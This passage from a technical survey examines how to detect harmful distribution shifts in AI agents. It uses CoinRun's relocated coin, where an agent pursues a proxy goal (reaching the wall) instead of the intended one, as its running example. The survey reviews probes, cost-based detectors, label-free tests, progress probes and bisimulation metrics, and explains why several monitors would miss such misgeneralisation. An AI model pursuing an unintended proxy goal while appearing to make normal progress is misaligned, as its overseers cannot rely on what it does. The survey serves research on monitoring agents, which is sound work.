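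Hilton and colleagues' result doesn't settle the question for a relocated coin. Their agent also trained with the coin at the end of the level, and the shape it mistook for a coin was beside a wall, so the feature might respond to a coin anywhere or only to one near a wall. The coin information might also fade before the second-to-last layer, where Trinh and colleagues looked. Hilton and colleagues found it much harder to identify recognisable features outside the third layer.

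Given this evidence, "not at all" is too strong a claim about CoinRun agents in general. It is still plausible that the second-last layer of Trinh and colleagues' agent contained little usable information about relocated coins. They blame PPO, which they say fails to capture parts of the world that aren't immediately relevant to reward. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also used PPO to train the expert, which does go for the coin. Langosco and colleagues' agents also learned to go for the coin when it was randomly placed in 2% of training levels. The difference is whether the training levels made the coin redundant or necessary for finding the reward.

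### What a direct probe would add

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activations while the network stays fixed. To test whether the agent's network registers the coin, researchers could take frames from the relocated-coin levels and make a copy of each with the coin erased. They would train a probe to distinguish the two versions using one layer's activations, then test it on new levels. Both versions would have the same ledges and enemies, so the probe couldn't rely on those instead of the coin.

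Running a separate probe on each layer would show where the information is. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) used this method on a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle. Its probes tried to read the directions in which the network would push the boxes, and they showed that the plan took shape in the early and middle layers. For the relocated coin, the possible results would have different consequences:

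| Where the probe finds the coin | Consequence for a detector |
|---|---|
| In the second-last layer | The information is there, but Deep SVDD missed it among other variation. |
| Only in earlier layers | A detector should read an earlier layer. |
| In no layer | A detector probably needs the raw image or another network. |

The first two results would mean that the agent's own features could be used better. The third would support Trinh and colleagues' conclusion, although a more flexible probe might still detect something that a simple one missed.

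A successful probe would show only that the information is available, not that the agent uses it. The simplest way to test whether the agent uses it is to erase the coin from a frame and compare the agent's action probabilities before and after. Another is to edit the network's weights. Hilton and colleagues did this to remove the influence of the buzzsaw feature, and the share of levels the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. So the feature mattered, but the network also had other ways to detect buzzsaws. Making a similar edit to the coin feature and testing the agent on relocated coins would show whether the coin still influences its actions.

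### Nineteen more environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the help experiment to 19 environments in a benchmark called YRC-Bench. Three are grid mazes, eleven are Procgen games and five are tasks for a simulated robot arm. A "novice" agent masters one set of tasks and then faces a different set, where it can hand control to an expert at any step and take it back later.

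Unlike the earlier experiment, YRC-Bench charges for help. If the expert earns an average reward of R̄ per step when it does the whole task, each step under its control costs α·R̄, where α runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the expert usually earns 10 over 100 steps, so R̄ is 0.1. With α at 0.4, a novice that earns 10 and uses the expert for 20 steps gets

10 − 20 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 9.2

The benchmark combines the results for several values of α into one number.

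Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments and found that no method was best overall. Even the most successful ones came first in only 3 environments. Random requests again did surprisingly well, beating more sophisticated methods in several environments. Scores based on the novice's output, such as its highest action probability, significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19.

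That comparison may be unfair to Deep SVDD, which ran with default settings. The paper also describes the novice as handing over control when Deep SVDD's anomaly score is below the threshold. That reverses the usual rule, since a high score normally means an unfamiliar input. This may only be an error in the description, but if the experiments used the rule as written, they provide little evidence of how well Deep SVDD works.

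Danesh and colleagues also trained helpers with access to the test tasks and the expert. In 15 of the 19 environments, helpers that could use the raw observations did better than those that had only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. This extends part of Trinh and colleagues' finding well beyond CoinRun. Training an agent to do a task alone often doesn't produce features that make it easy to learn when the agent needs help. The advantage was smaller in the grid mazes, where the observations are simple and the novice's features contain most of the relevant information.

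YRC-Bench includes CoinRun but does not repeat the relocated-coin experiment. Its novice trains on easy levels and then plays hard ones with more complex terrain. A difficult jump may make the agent uncertain about what to do, and an output score can detect that. In the climbing game Climber, one of the benchmark's successes, output scores separated hard but familiar obstacles from truly new gaps about as well as the helpers trained on the test tasks. The relocated coin causes a different kind of failure, because the agent can already run past the coin and has no reason to be uncertain until it reaches the wall.

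## Detectors tied to task performance

The CoinRun agent earns less reward when the coin has moved. A monitor could therefore track the agent's performance instead of the level's appearance. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) built an OOD detector for robots on this principle.

### A shift defined by its cost

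Farid and colleagues describe the robot's task with a cost between 0 and 1. The cost C_E(π) is what the policy π incurs during one episode in environment E, where the environment is everything outside the robot, such as the object it has to grasp or the wind. A robot arm might get a cost of 0 when it lifts the object and 1 when it doesn't. If D is the distribution of training environments and D′ the distribution of new ones, the new environments count as OOD when the policy's expected cost is higher in them:

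C_D′(π) > C_D(π)

Otherwise they count as "within distribution", however strange they look. By this criterion, a repainted room is not OOD if the robot works as well there as before.

Nobody knows C_D(π) exactly. The average cost over the training environments tends to be too optimistic, because training has fitted the policy to those environments. Farid and colleagues therefore use PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") to put an upper limit on it. Before training, they choose a "prior" distribution P₀ over policies, such as a normal distribution over a network's weights. Training on m environments produces a new distribution P, and they draw a single policy from it and keep that one. If C_S(π) is this policy's average cost in training, then with probability at least 1 − δ

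C_D(π) ≤ C_S(π) + √R

R = [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / (2m)

D₂ measures how far training moved the distribution away from the prior, so a policy that had to change a lot to fit its training data gets a looser bound. Training on more environments tightens the bound. With δ at 0.01 and D₂ at 0, the margin √R is about 0.14 for 500 environments and 0.03 for 10,000.

The robot then runs n trials in the new environments. Let τ be the amount by which its average cost exceeds the bound, or 0 if it doesn't. The p-value is the probability of an average cost at least this high if the expected cost had not risen. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expected value, and it gives

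p ≤ exp(−2nτ²)

Suppose the bound is 0.10 and the robot fails 6 of 10 trials. The average cost is 0.60, so τ is 0.50 and the p-value is at most exp(−2 × 10 × 0.25) = exp(−5), or about 0.007. Three failures in 10 would give 0.45, which is no evidence of a shift. The p-value is valid only if the training bound holds, which it does with probability at least 1 − δ.

Hoeffding's inequality works for any cost between 0 and 1, but its p-values are conservative. When every trial either succeeds or fails, the p-value can be calculated exactly, and for 6 failures in 10 trials it is about 0.00015. Small increases in the failure rate also take many trials to confirm. If the robot fails 20% of its trials, it takes about 150 trials for the p-value from Hoeffding's inequality to fall to 0.05.

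### Two error rates and a third answer

A second version of the detector estimates how much the expected cost has risen. It subtracts both the training bound and a margin for the small number of trials from the average cost:

ΔC = C_S′(π) − √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n) − bound

Here C_S′(π) is the average cost in the new trials. With δ′ at 0.04 and the same 6 failures in 10, the expression equals 0.60 − 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.10, which is positive, so the detector outputs "OOD". The probability of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′, or 5% in this example. This limits how often harmless conditions trigger an alarm, but the share of alarms that are false also depends on how common harmful shifts are.

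A second calculation uses a lower limit on the training cost to decide when the new environments are within distribution, with its own limit on errors. If neither calculation reaches a decision, the detector outputs "unknown".

The guarantee on both error rates is weaker than it sounds because "unknown" doesn't count as an error, so a detector that always returned "unknown" would have error rates of zero. It is also hard for a good policy to get an all-clear. With 10 trials, the margin is 0.40, so ten flawless trials can produce an all-clear only if the policy failed at least 40% of the time in training.

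### Mugs, bowls and wind

In the first experiment, Farid and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up 500 mugs and reported a cost bound of 0.1. They then gave it bowls. The detectors raised an alarm after 4 trials in simulation and 3 with a real arm. The formula above gives a bound of at least 0.14 for 500 environments, so the reported 0.1 is puzzling. The difference hardly matters for the bowls, because three failures in a row give a p-value of at most 0.008 with a bound of 0.10 and 0.012 with a bound of 0.14.

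They also spread real mugs over wider and wider areas and tried 10 grasps for each area. The alarm came only when the area reached 0.5 metres wide, compared with 0.4 metres in simulation.

In the second experiment, a drone had to fly between obstacles, and its cost depended on how close it came to them. With a threshold of 500 millimetres, for example, a closest approach of 200 millimetres gives a cost of 0.6, and anything beyond the threshold gives a cost of zero.

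Farid and colleagues compared their detectors with the maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit on simulated courses with four randomly placed obstacles. The layout was new, but the drone's expected cost was 0.02 lower than in training, so any alarm would count as false by their criterion. They scored the courses in sets of ten. The maximum softmax probability flagged all of the sets, the maximum logit 98.6%, and the cost-based detectors 0.1%.

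The cost-based detectors had information that the other two lacked, so the result mainly shows how useful the costs are. When the cost rose only slightly, the output scores flagged more of the sets, but they also raised too many alarms on new courses from the training distribution.

With a real drone, 10 flights per condition were enough for the detectors to flag the strongest wind, about 5 metres per second. The drone's policy saw only a depth image, which doesn't show wind, so a score based on the policy's output could not have flagged it. The detectors didn't flag real courses with narrower gaps, where the p-value was at most 0.19. Ten flights may have been too few to reveal a moderate drop in task performance.

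### Failures come first

Farid and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors can respond only after the robot has performed poorly, and they suggest using predicted performance instead. Such a delay is acceptable if a robot drops a few mugs before the alarm, but not if a self-driving car has a few collisions.

In CoinRun, the natural cost is 1 when the agent misses the coin and 0 when it gets the coin. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested missed about 41% of relocated coins. With a cost bound of 0.10, τ would be about 0.31, and the detector would need about 16 levels to reach a p-value of 0.05. It would need no information about coins or walls beyond the cost.

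But if the designers record the cost as 0 whenever the player reaches the end of the level, the cost will stay low on relocated levels, because the agent reaches the end there too, and no number of trials will raise the alarm. The designers can't tell from the training data that they chose the wrong cost, because the two costs are nearly identical on the training levels. A cost estimated by a network can have the same fault. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, the critic predicted the most reward at the wall, whether or not a coin was there.

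### Harm tests that run continuously

Farid and colleagues' guarantees apply to a fixed set of trials. An operator who checks after every trial has many chances to raise a false alarm over an unlucky streak. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated this problem in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using an ordinary statistical bound that should fail 10% of the time. The bound failed at that rate when they checked it once, but under continuous monitoring the share of runs with a false alarm soon rose well above 10%.

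Their own test stays valid however often someone checks it. It compares a model's risk (its expected loss, such as its error rate) before and after deployment. The operator chooses an acceptable increase ε, and the alarm goes off when

L_t > U + ε

U is an upper limit on the original risk, computed from labelled examples that the model didn't train on. L_t is a lower limit on the risk in use after t inputs, and it is built to hold at every t at once. If the original error rate is 10% with a margin of 2.5 percentage points, and ε is 5 points, the alarm goes off once L_t passes 17.5%. As long as the true risk stays within the tolerance, the probability of a false alarm is at most δ, however long the test runs.

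This guarantee covers every kind of harmless shift, including changes in the correct labels. The loss must be bounded and the inputs independent, but their distribution can keep drifting. The test also needs the true labels for at least some inputs, though these labels can arrive late.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried it on a network that recognises handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Among several corruptions, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although this looks like the mildest change to a person. For a classifier that outputs a set of possible labels, only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

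Later tests build on this idea. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay before an alarm shrinks as the harm grows. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the running average risk has risen too far above its normal level, again with a limit on false alarms.

### Predicting errors without labels

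Labels are often expensive or slow to arrive. A hospital may have to wait two weeks to learn whether a prediction of death within 14 days was right. Amoukou and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the first one's errors and run the test on the predicted errors. The predicted sizes can be inaccurate as long as they separate the inputs with the largest errors from those with the smallest.

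Without labels, it is difficult to establish whether predictions remain reliable after a shift. In CoinRun, an error model trained on the ordinary levels would learn from failures caused by pits and enemies, but hardly any caused by running past a coin. It would therefore be unlikely to predict an error when the coin moved.

A 2025 method by Prinster and colleagues adapts to mild covariate shifts and raises an alarm for harmful shifts, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). It is also meant to diagnose whether a harmful shift is a concept shift or an extreme covariate shift.

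### Disagreement as a sign of harm

Another group of methods looks for other models that fit the training data equally well but give different answers on the new inputs. If such models are easy to find, the training data did not settle the right answer there. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, call their version Detectron. It works on a batch of unlabelled inputs:

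1. Train new classifiers to match the correct labels on the training data and to contradict the deployed model on the batch.
2. Record the share of the batch on which at least one of them contradicts it.
3. Repeat this with many batches of ordinary data to find out how much disagreement is normal.
4. Raise an alarm if the new batch produces more disagreement than 95% of the ordinary ones.

Agreement on the training examples takes priority over disagreement on the batch. In a batch of 50, each disagreement counts 1/51 as much as one correct training example, so disagreeing with the model on the whole batch counts less than getting one more training example right.

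Detectron needs few inputs. With 10 images of tissue from a different hospital, it detected the shift 97% of the time. With CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that closely resembles CIFAR-10, it detected the shift 37% of the time with 10 images and 83% with 50. Detectron assumes a covariate shift. Its 5% false-alarm rate applies when nothing has shifted, and Ginsberg and colleagues give no limit on false alarms for harmless shifts.

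This approach is promising for the relocated coin. Once the coin has moved, a policy that seeks it and one that runs to the right make different moves, so a search for disagreement could find the difference. However, an agent that had correctly learned to seek the coin could trigger the same alarm, because a policy that runs to the right would choose different moves. Disagreement would show that the training levels were consistent with more than one goal, but not whether the agent had learned the wrong one.

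*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a successor that avoids retraining and doesn't need the training data once the model is in use. The model's last layer represents a distribution over possible outputs. D3M draws many sets of predictions from this distribution and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's usual answers. It raises an alarm if that rate is unusually high.

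D3M also assumes a covariate shift. An idealised version provably keeps its false-alarm rate close to the chosen level under "non-deteriorating" shifts. A shift counts as non-deteriorating if no classifier that does well on the training distribution disagrees with the model more often on the new data than on the old. A shift can fail this condition even when the model's accuracy stays the same, and then the guarantee doesn't apply.

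No real shift can meet their condition for disagreement to imply a loss of accuracy. The condition requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is the total variation distance between the old and new inputs and ε is the model's original error. But the probability of any event, including disagreement, can change by at most κ. If κ is 0.3 and ε is 0.05, disagreement would have to rise by at least 0.7, but it can rise by at most 0.3.

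The experiments are more encouraging. On hospital records, a model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. D3M also detected the harmful shift when a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 was applied to other age groups. Its results varied a lot on smaller tests. With batches of 50 heart-disease patients, it detected the shift 69% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. Detectron detected it 82% of the time, with a stricter false-alarm setting of 5% compared with D3M's 10%.

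### False alarms on fourteen shifts

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, test most directly whether a detector raises false alarms on harmless shifts. A PFN, or prior-fitted network, makes predictions from tables of data. It takes a labelled training set as part of its input, so it needs no retraining for a new task. Their detector, CALD, briefly adjusts the last part of the network to stay correct on a small labelled "anchor" set of ordinary data while contradicting its original predictions on the new batch. These aims conflict when the new batch is also ordinary, which keeps the loss on the anchor set high. They tend to conflict less after a harmful shift, so CALD raises an alarm when that loss is unusually low.

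They tested 14 shifts with batches of 128 inputs and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. Each detector's threshold allowed a 5% false alarm rate on unshifted data. The table averages their published results over the seven harmless and seven harmful shifts. TabICL and TabPFN are the two networks they used with CALD.

| Detector | False alarms on harmless shifts | Detection of harmful shifts |
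|---|---|---|
| CALD on TabICL | 43% | 95% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 53% | 77% |
| Softmax probability | 55% | 95% |
| GradOrth (uses gradients) | 36% | 76% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 39% | 65% |
| Nearest neighbours | 86% | 86% |

The nearest-neighbour detector does no better on average than an alarm that goes off at random 86% of the time. CALD on TabICL has the best combination of detection and false-alarm rates, but the softmax probability detects as many harmful shifts with a false-alarm rate only 12 points higher. CALD's results in the table are somewhat optimistic because its setting for each dataset was chosen using known OOD data. The CALD paper reports similar average detection with one fixed setting.

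The averages combine datasets with very different results. CALD on TabICL raised no false alarms on a dataset about adult incomes, where the shift made the network more accurate, but it raised false alarms on every batch from a bank's marketing data.

The authors explain why a detector that reads features can't avoid this entirely. Let M be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong, with probability P(M) before the shift and Q(M) after it. If the correct labels stay the same, the loss of accuracy is

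Q(M) − P(M)

Suppose a bank's model is wrong only about self-employed customers, who make up 10% of its clients. If pensioners replace students among the other clients, the error rate stays at 10%, but the features of many inputs change. A detector that responds to any change in the features will flag the pensioners. Avoiding this false alarm requires knowing which customers the model gets wrong, and without labels the bank can only guess.

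### Progress signals in robots

A robot that keeps getting closer to finishing its task is probably not failing. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) use this idea to build a failure alarm for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They studied π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, in simulation.

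They define progress as the share of an episode's time that remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. A linear probe estimates it from the network's internal activations. If the probe's output at step t is τ_pred, and the task usually takes T steps, the alarm score is

V(t) = τ_pred − (1 − t/T)

After 60 of an expected 100 steps, 0.4 of the time should remain. If the probe's estimate is 0.7, the robot seems to be behind schedule, and the score is 0.3.

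Bhardwaj and colleagues created OOD inputs by adding noise, blur, colour changes or black patches to the camera images partway through an episode. They fitted each detector on three tasks ("seen") and also tested it on three others ("unseen"), although π0.5 itself had trained on all six. The table gives AUROCs for single decisions, made each time the model plans its next movements, and for whole episodes, each represented by its highest alarm score. SAFE-MLP is a small network that learns from labelled OOD examples.

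| Detector | Decisions, seen | Decisions, unseen | Episodes, seen | Episodes, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.796 | 0.833 | 0.910 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.986 | 0.859 | 0.775 | 0.719 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.917 | 0.935 | 0.904 | 0.917 |

The progress score uses no OOD examples, and its performance on single decisions carries over to unseen tasks. The Mahalanobis distance is nearly perfect on seen tasks but loses much of its advantage on unseen ones. In a separate test with kinds of image damage that SAFE-MLP had not trained on, the progress score had an AUROC of 0.960 for whole episodes, compared with 0.894 for SAFE-MLP.

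This detector would probably classify progress toward a proxy goal as normal. When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the fruit named in the instruction "put the pear onto the plate", the probe's output hardly changed, and the robot still reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes with a changed instruction.

They also swapped the positions of the target and another object, which is close to moving the coin. The robot grasped the target in 3 of 18 episodes and reached for its old location in the rest. They didn't report alarm scores for these episodes, but when a robot smoothly picks up the wrong fruit and puts it on the plate, there is little sign of a delay for the probe to detect. The detector was also weaker on single decisions when the colours changed (0.750) than when the image was blurred (0.994). Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the robot can still make plausible progress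 when the colours are wrong.

A similar probe in CoinRun could learn to estimate the time left before the agent reaches the wall. Its score would stay low while the agent ran past the coin. The score would rise only when the agent was at the wall and the episode had lasted longer than usual.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained a probe to take the instruction into account. They gave it examples in which the instruction named the wrong object and labelled these as showing no progress. The new probe responded to changed instructions but was much worse at measuring ordinary progress. The share of variation it explained (R²) fell from 0.95 to 0.33. To build it, they also had to know in advance that the robot might ignore the instruction.

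## Telling a detector which features matter

Bhardwaj and colleagues could teach their probe about wrong objects because they already knew the robot might ignore its instructions. CoinRun's ordinary training levels don't reveal a similar risk, because they fit both goals equally well.

### Why the training data can't settle it

Friedl, Ward and colleagues define this situation formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). Let U be the goal designers reward in training and Ũ a different goal. Training is ambiguous between the two if they have the same best policies under every training distribution. Ũ diverges substantially from U if, under some other distribution, every policy that is best for Ũ performs very badly on U. They prove that when both conditions hold, a training method that could produce any agent optimal in training may produce one that pursues Ũ in new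 situations.

The word "may" is needed because a learning algorithm that happened to favour coins over walls would avoid the problem. The result also applies to systems that answer questions. Suppose a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's verdicts, all of which are right. It could learn either to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's verdict, and these would give different answers only when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

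A similar argument applies to detectors. Suppose one team of game designers wants the player to collect the coin, while another wants the player to finish the level and uses the coin only to mark the finish. Both teams record the same levels, moves and rewards, so any procedure that builds a detector from these records alone gives them the same detector. If the coin is moved away from the finish, only the first team needs an alarm, but the detector gives both teams the same score.

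The detector could still detect that the coin is no longer at the end of the level. But training levels contain many regularities, and new levels will break many of them harmlessly. To identify the change that matters, the detector needs information from outside the training levels.

### Labels for what to ignore

An operator can tell a detector which features don't matter. In *Red PANDA*, Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen (2022) give the example of a system that looks for traffic violations. If every taxi driver in its training videos was a woman and every bus driver a man, it may flag a woman who is driving a bus legally. Their method therefore lets the operator label a "nuisance" feature, such as the driver's gender, for the detector to ignore. They argue that this is more realistic than asking the operator for the relevant features, because anomalies are unexpected.

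Their method fine-tunes a pretrained image network to turn each image into a code. Training pushes apart the codes of different images that share a nuisance label, but never compares images with different labels. This spreads each label's codes over the same sphere in a similar way, so the label should be hard to predict from a code. A second network is trained to rebuild the image from the code and the label together, which helps keep the image's other information in the code. The alarm score is the distance from an image's code to the nearest training code.

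One test used pictures of cars from many angles, with the angle as the nuisance feature. They counted car models absent from training as anomalies, and known models seen from an angle missing from their training pictures as harmless novelty. The other tests used toys, again with camera angle as the nuisance, and shoes, with the nuisance being whether the picture was a photograph or a sketch. The table compares their method with nearest neighbours on the unmodified pretrained features. The first pair of AUROCs measures how well the score ranks anomalies above harmless novelty. The second measures how often it ranks harmless novelty above familiar images, so 0.5 is ideal.

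| Test | Anomaly above harmless novelty: unmodified | With labels | Harmless novelty above familiar: unmodified | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.916 | 0.980 | 0.564 | 0.506 |
| Toys | 0.768 | 0.943 | 0.819 | 0.581 |
| Shoes | 0.455 | 0.719 | 0.631 | 0.711 |

The labels nearly removed the false alarms for cars and greatly reduced them for toys. For shoes, the labels made harmless novelty stand out more from familiar images, although the anomalies then stood out even more.

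The method needs the relevant features to vary in similar ways under each nuisance label, and Cohen and colleagues expect it to do much worse when there is little overlap. The mirrored CoinRun is an extreme case. In training, every level that ends on the left also has its coin on the left. If the operator labels the side of the level's end as a nuisance, a code that recorded the coin's side would reveal the label. Training discourages such codes, and the second network can infer the coin's side from the label anyway, so the detector would learn to ignore the coin. Labelling the colour of the sky is safer, but it only teaches the detector to ignore that one feature.

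### The cost of extra features

Removing distractions helps because each one dilutes the score. Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, analyse a detector that measures d independent features, each with a variance of 1, and flags inputs far from the average. An anomaly shifts one feature by Δ and leaves the rest alone. For large d, the rate of correct alarms exceeds the rate of false alarms by about

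Δ² · exp(−y²/2) / √(4πd)

where y depends on the false-alarm rate and is about 1.64 for a rate of 5%. The advantage shrinks with the square root of the number of features. If the shift is three standard deviations, a detector that measures only the relevant feature catches about 85% of anomalies at that false-alarm rate. With 100 features it catches about 16%, and with 10,000 it catches less than 6%, hardly better than random alarms.

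Training a detector on labels for a chosen feature can help a lot, but only if that feature is the relevant one. Reiss and colleagues trained networks to classify images by one labelled attribute, then used nearest neighbours to look for new values of an attribute. When new car models counted as anomalies, the AUROC was 0.968 if the network had trained on car model labels and 0.671 if it had trained on viewing angle labels. Pretrained features with no guidance reached 0.879, so training on the wrong attribute gave worse results than using no guidance.

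The badly guided network still encoded the difference between car models. A linear classifier trained on the network's features with labelled anomalies reached 0.980. As Li and colleagues also found, the useful directions depend on which OOD inputs appear, so a detector can have the information and still give it too little weight. Wrong guidance doesn't always harm detection. For photographs of faces, training on expression labels barely affected the detection of new head angles, which had an AUROC of 0.998.

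### A description in words

Labelling thousands of images is laborious, and a sentence is much cheaper. Yun, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection*, let the user write short descriptions that vary only in the relevant attribute, such as photographs of different kinds of bird. CLIP turns each description into a vector. The differences between these vectors should then reflect the kind of bird. Principal component analysis finds their main directions c₁ to c_d, and the method keeps only the part of an image's feature vector v that lies along them:

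v_guide = Σ_k (v·c_k) c_k

where each c_k has length 1. The user can instead describe something to ignore, such as backgrounds, and the method subtracts that part:

v_ignore = v − Σ_k (v·c_k) c_k

The detector then compares the result with its nearest neighbours among the training images.

Yun and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, using only waterbirds on water as training data and counting landbirds on any background as anomalies. The AUROC was 0.823 without guidance and 0.956 when the descriptions named kinds of bird. Naming what to ignore may be easier for the user, but telling the detector to ignore the background raised the AUROC only to 0.848. Yun and colleagues say their method is not meant to discover which attributes are relevant.

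A user can also describe in words what the detector should flag. In *AnyAnomaly* (2025), the user names an abnormal event to look for in a video, such as a person on a road. The simplest version asks a vision-language model to rate from 0 to 1 how well each frame matches the text. For CoinRun, the text could be "a coin that is not next to the end wall".

A detector that accepts text instructions may not follow them. Samele, Lomurno and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection*, instructed three detectors to inspect one part of a product. In the easier test, all the normal images were free of defects. In the harder test, images with defects in other parts also counted as normal, so a detector had to follow the instruction to do well. The table gives AUROCs, including those for a version of LogSAD that Samele and colleagues modified to follow instructions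 better.

| Detector | Normal images have no defects | Defects elsewhere also count as normal |
|---|---|---|
| AnomalyGPT | 0.903 | 0.663 |
| AA-CLIP | 0.791 | 0.647 |
| LogSAD | 0.976 | 0.730 |
| LogSAD with a mask | 0.736 | 0.651 |

All three original detectors still responded to damage on a cable's outer insulation when the instruction was to inspect only the grey wire inside.

The mask keeps an image patch only if it matches the description of the requested part better than that of any other part. It cut the drop between the two tests from 24.6 to 8.5 percentage points, which is why Samele and colleagues count it as a partial success. But the masked version did worse on both tests, so the smaller drop mostly reflects a lower starting point. The mask did help when the instruction covered three parts, raising the result on the harder test from 0.918 to 0.950.

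Training can also make the prompt's wording irrelevant. Many of these detectors keep the text vectors fixed and train an "adapter" that adjusts the image features to fit them. *Do Words Matter?* (2026) proves that the direction of the text vectors is then unidentifiable, because the adapter can compensate for a change in direction. So even when a prompt is sensible, users can't assume that its meaning determines what the detector flags.

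### Words and small changes of position

A description of the relocated coin has to include the coin's position, which image-text similarity scores capture poorly. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) pasted pictures into each cell of a three-by-three grid and compared the resulting image with a caption. In all five models tested, the similarity hardly changed with position. A score that compares a CoinRun screen with the words "a coin" could be just as insensitive to where the coin is. The score might not reflect the coin at all, since *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) found that small or off-centre objects can be missing from CLIP's summary of an image.

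The position may still be encoded elsewhere in the network. *Readout Blindness* (2026) used an image encoder's features to estimate where two objects were, then checked whether the estimates contradicted the labelled relation between them. They did so 147 times with CLIP and 36 times with the newer SigLIP2 on the same images. A better way of reading the features could therefore recover positions that the usual similarity score misses.

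Models that answer questions about images are much better at simple relations. According to *Lost in Space?* (2026), GPT-5 and the larger Qwen models are nearly perfect at telling whether one object is to the left or right of another in a single picture.

Comparing two nearly identical pictures is harder. In *VLM-SubtleBench* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2026), the best model, GPT-5-thinking, answered 59.9% of questions about spatial changes correctly, compared with 95% for people and 36.6% for guessing. In experiments with simple shapes and the older GPT-4o, Kim and colleagues found that the distance an object moved relative to its size mattered more than the distance in pixels. This is mildly encouraging for noticing that the coin has moved, because the coin is small and can move a long way.

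Newer models still struggle when they aren't told what to look for. *Four Tokens to Find Waldo* (2026) asked models to find every difference between two images. Gemini 3.5 Flash found exactly the right set in 17.3% of cases and GPT-5.6 Terra in 7.7%. Gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model, reached 24.0% when it compared matching crops instead of whole images, and its F1 score, which penalises both missed and invented differences, rose from 13.1 to 65.9.

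The strongest current models probably do better than this. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), GPT-6 Astra beat the next-best general models by 13.6 points on logical reasoning about images and 12.4 points on reasoning across several views. But a monitor has to be right on frame after frame, and *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found that 18 models were often inconsistent on easy tasks. The inconsistencies were concentrated in basic visual perception, where extra thinking time helped little.

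Asking a model whether the coin is next to the end wall is much closer to the single-picture task than to an open search for differences. A current model could plausibly answer well whenever the coin and the wall are both on the screen. But someone must first think to ask, and a person who suspects that the coin's position matters could instead vary it in training.

### Distances based on consequences

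A third approach tries to get relevance from the task itself, by treating two states as similar if they lead to similar rewards. A bisimulation metric makes this precise. *Robust Representation Learning by Clustering with Bisimulation Metrics for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the standard definition:

d(s₁, s₂) = max_a [ (1−c) · |r(s₁,a) − r(s₂,a)| + c · W₁(P(·|s₁,a), P(·|s₂,a); d) ]

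Here r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, P(·|s,a) is the distribution of next states, and c (0 ≤ c < 1) sets the weight of the future. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. W₁ measures that movement using d itself, so the distance between two states depends on the distances between their possible next states.

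Two CoinRun screens that differ only in the colour of the sky are at distance 0, because every sequence of actions earns the same rewards in both. Nobody has to label the sky as a nuisance. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes the usual way to build such distances into a network φ, which is to train it to minimise the average of

(‖φ(s_i) − φ(s_j)‖ − d(s_i, s_j))²

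over pairs of states. A detector could then flag any screen whose features are far from those of every training screen. It should ignore a repainted sky and react to a relocated coin, provided that the reward function it uses is right about the coin.

The training levels can't guarantee that. Take a screen where the player is one step to the left of a coin in the middle of a level, and a copy with the coin erased. Under the designers' reward, moving right earns 10 in the first screen and 0 in the second. With c at 0.9, the distance between them is at least

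(1 − 0.9) × |10 − 0| = 1

Suppose the detector has learned its reward function from the training levels and attributes both the reward and the end of the episode to the wall. It predicts no reward on either screen and predicts that the coin will make no difference later, so the distance is 0.

The two reward functions agree on every training level, so estimating the metric better doesn't help. The critic in Langosco and colleagues' experiment was close to the second kind.

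Many methods use a version of the metric that considers only what the agent's own policy π would do. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes it as

d_π(s₁, s₂) = |R_π(s₁) − R_π(s₂)| + γ · W₁(P_π(·|s₁), P_π(·|s₂); d_π)

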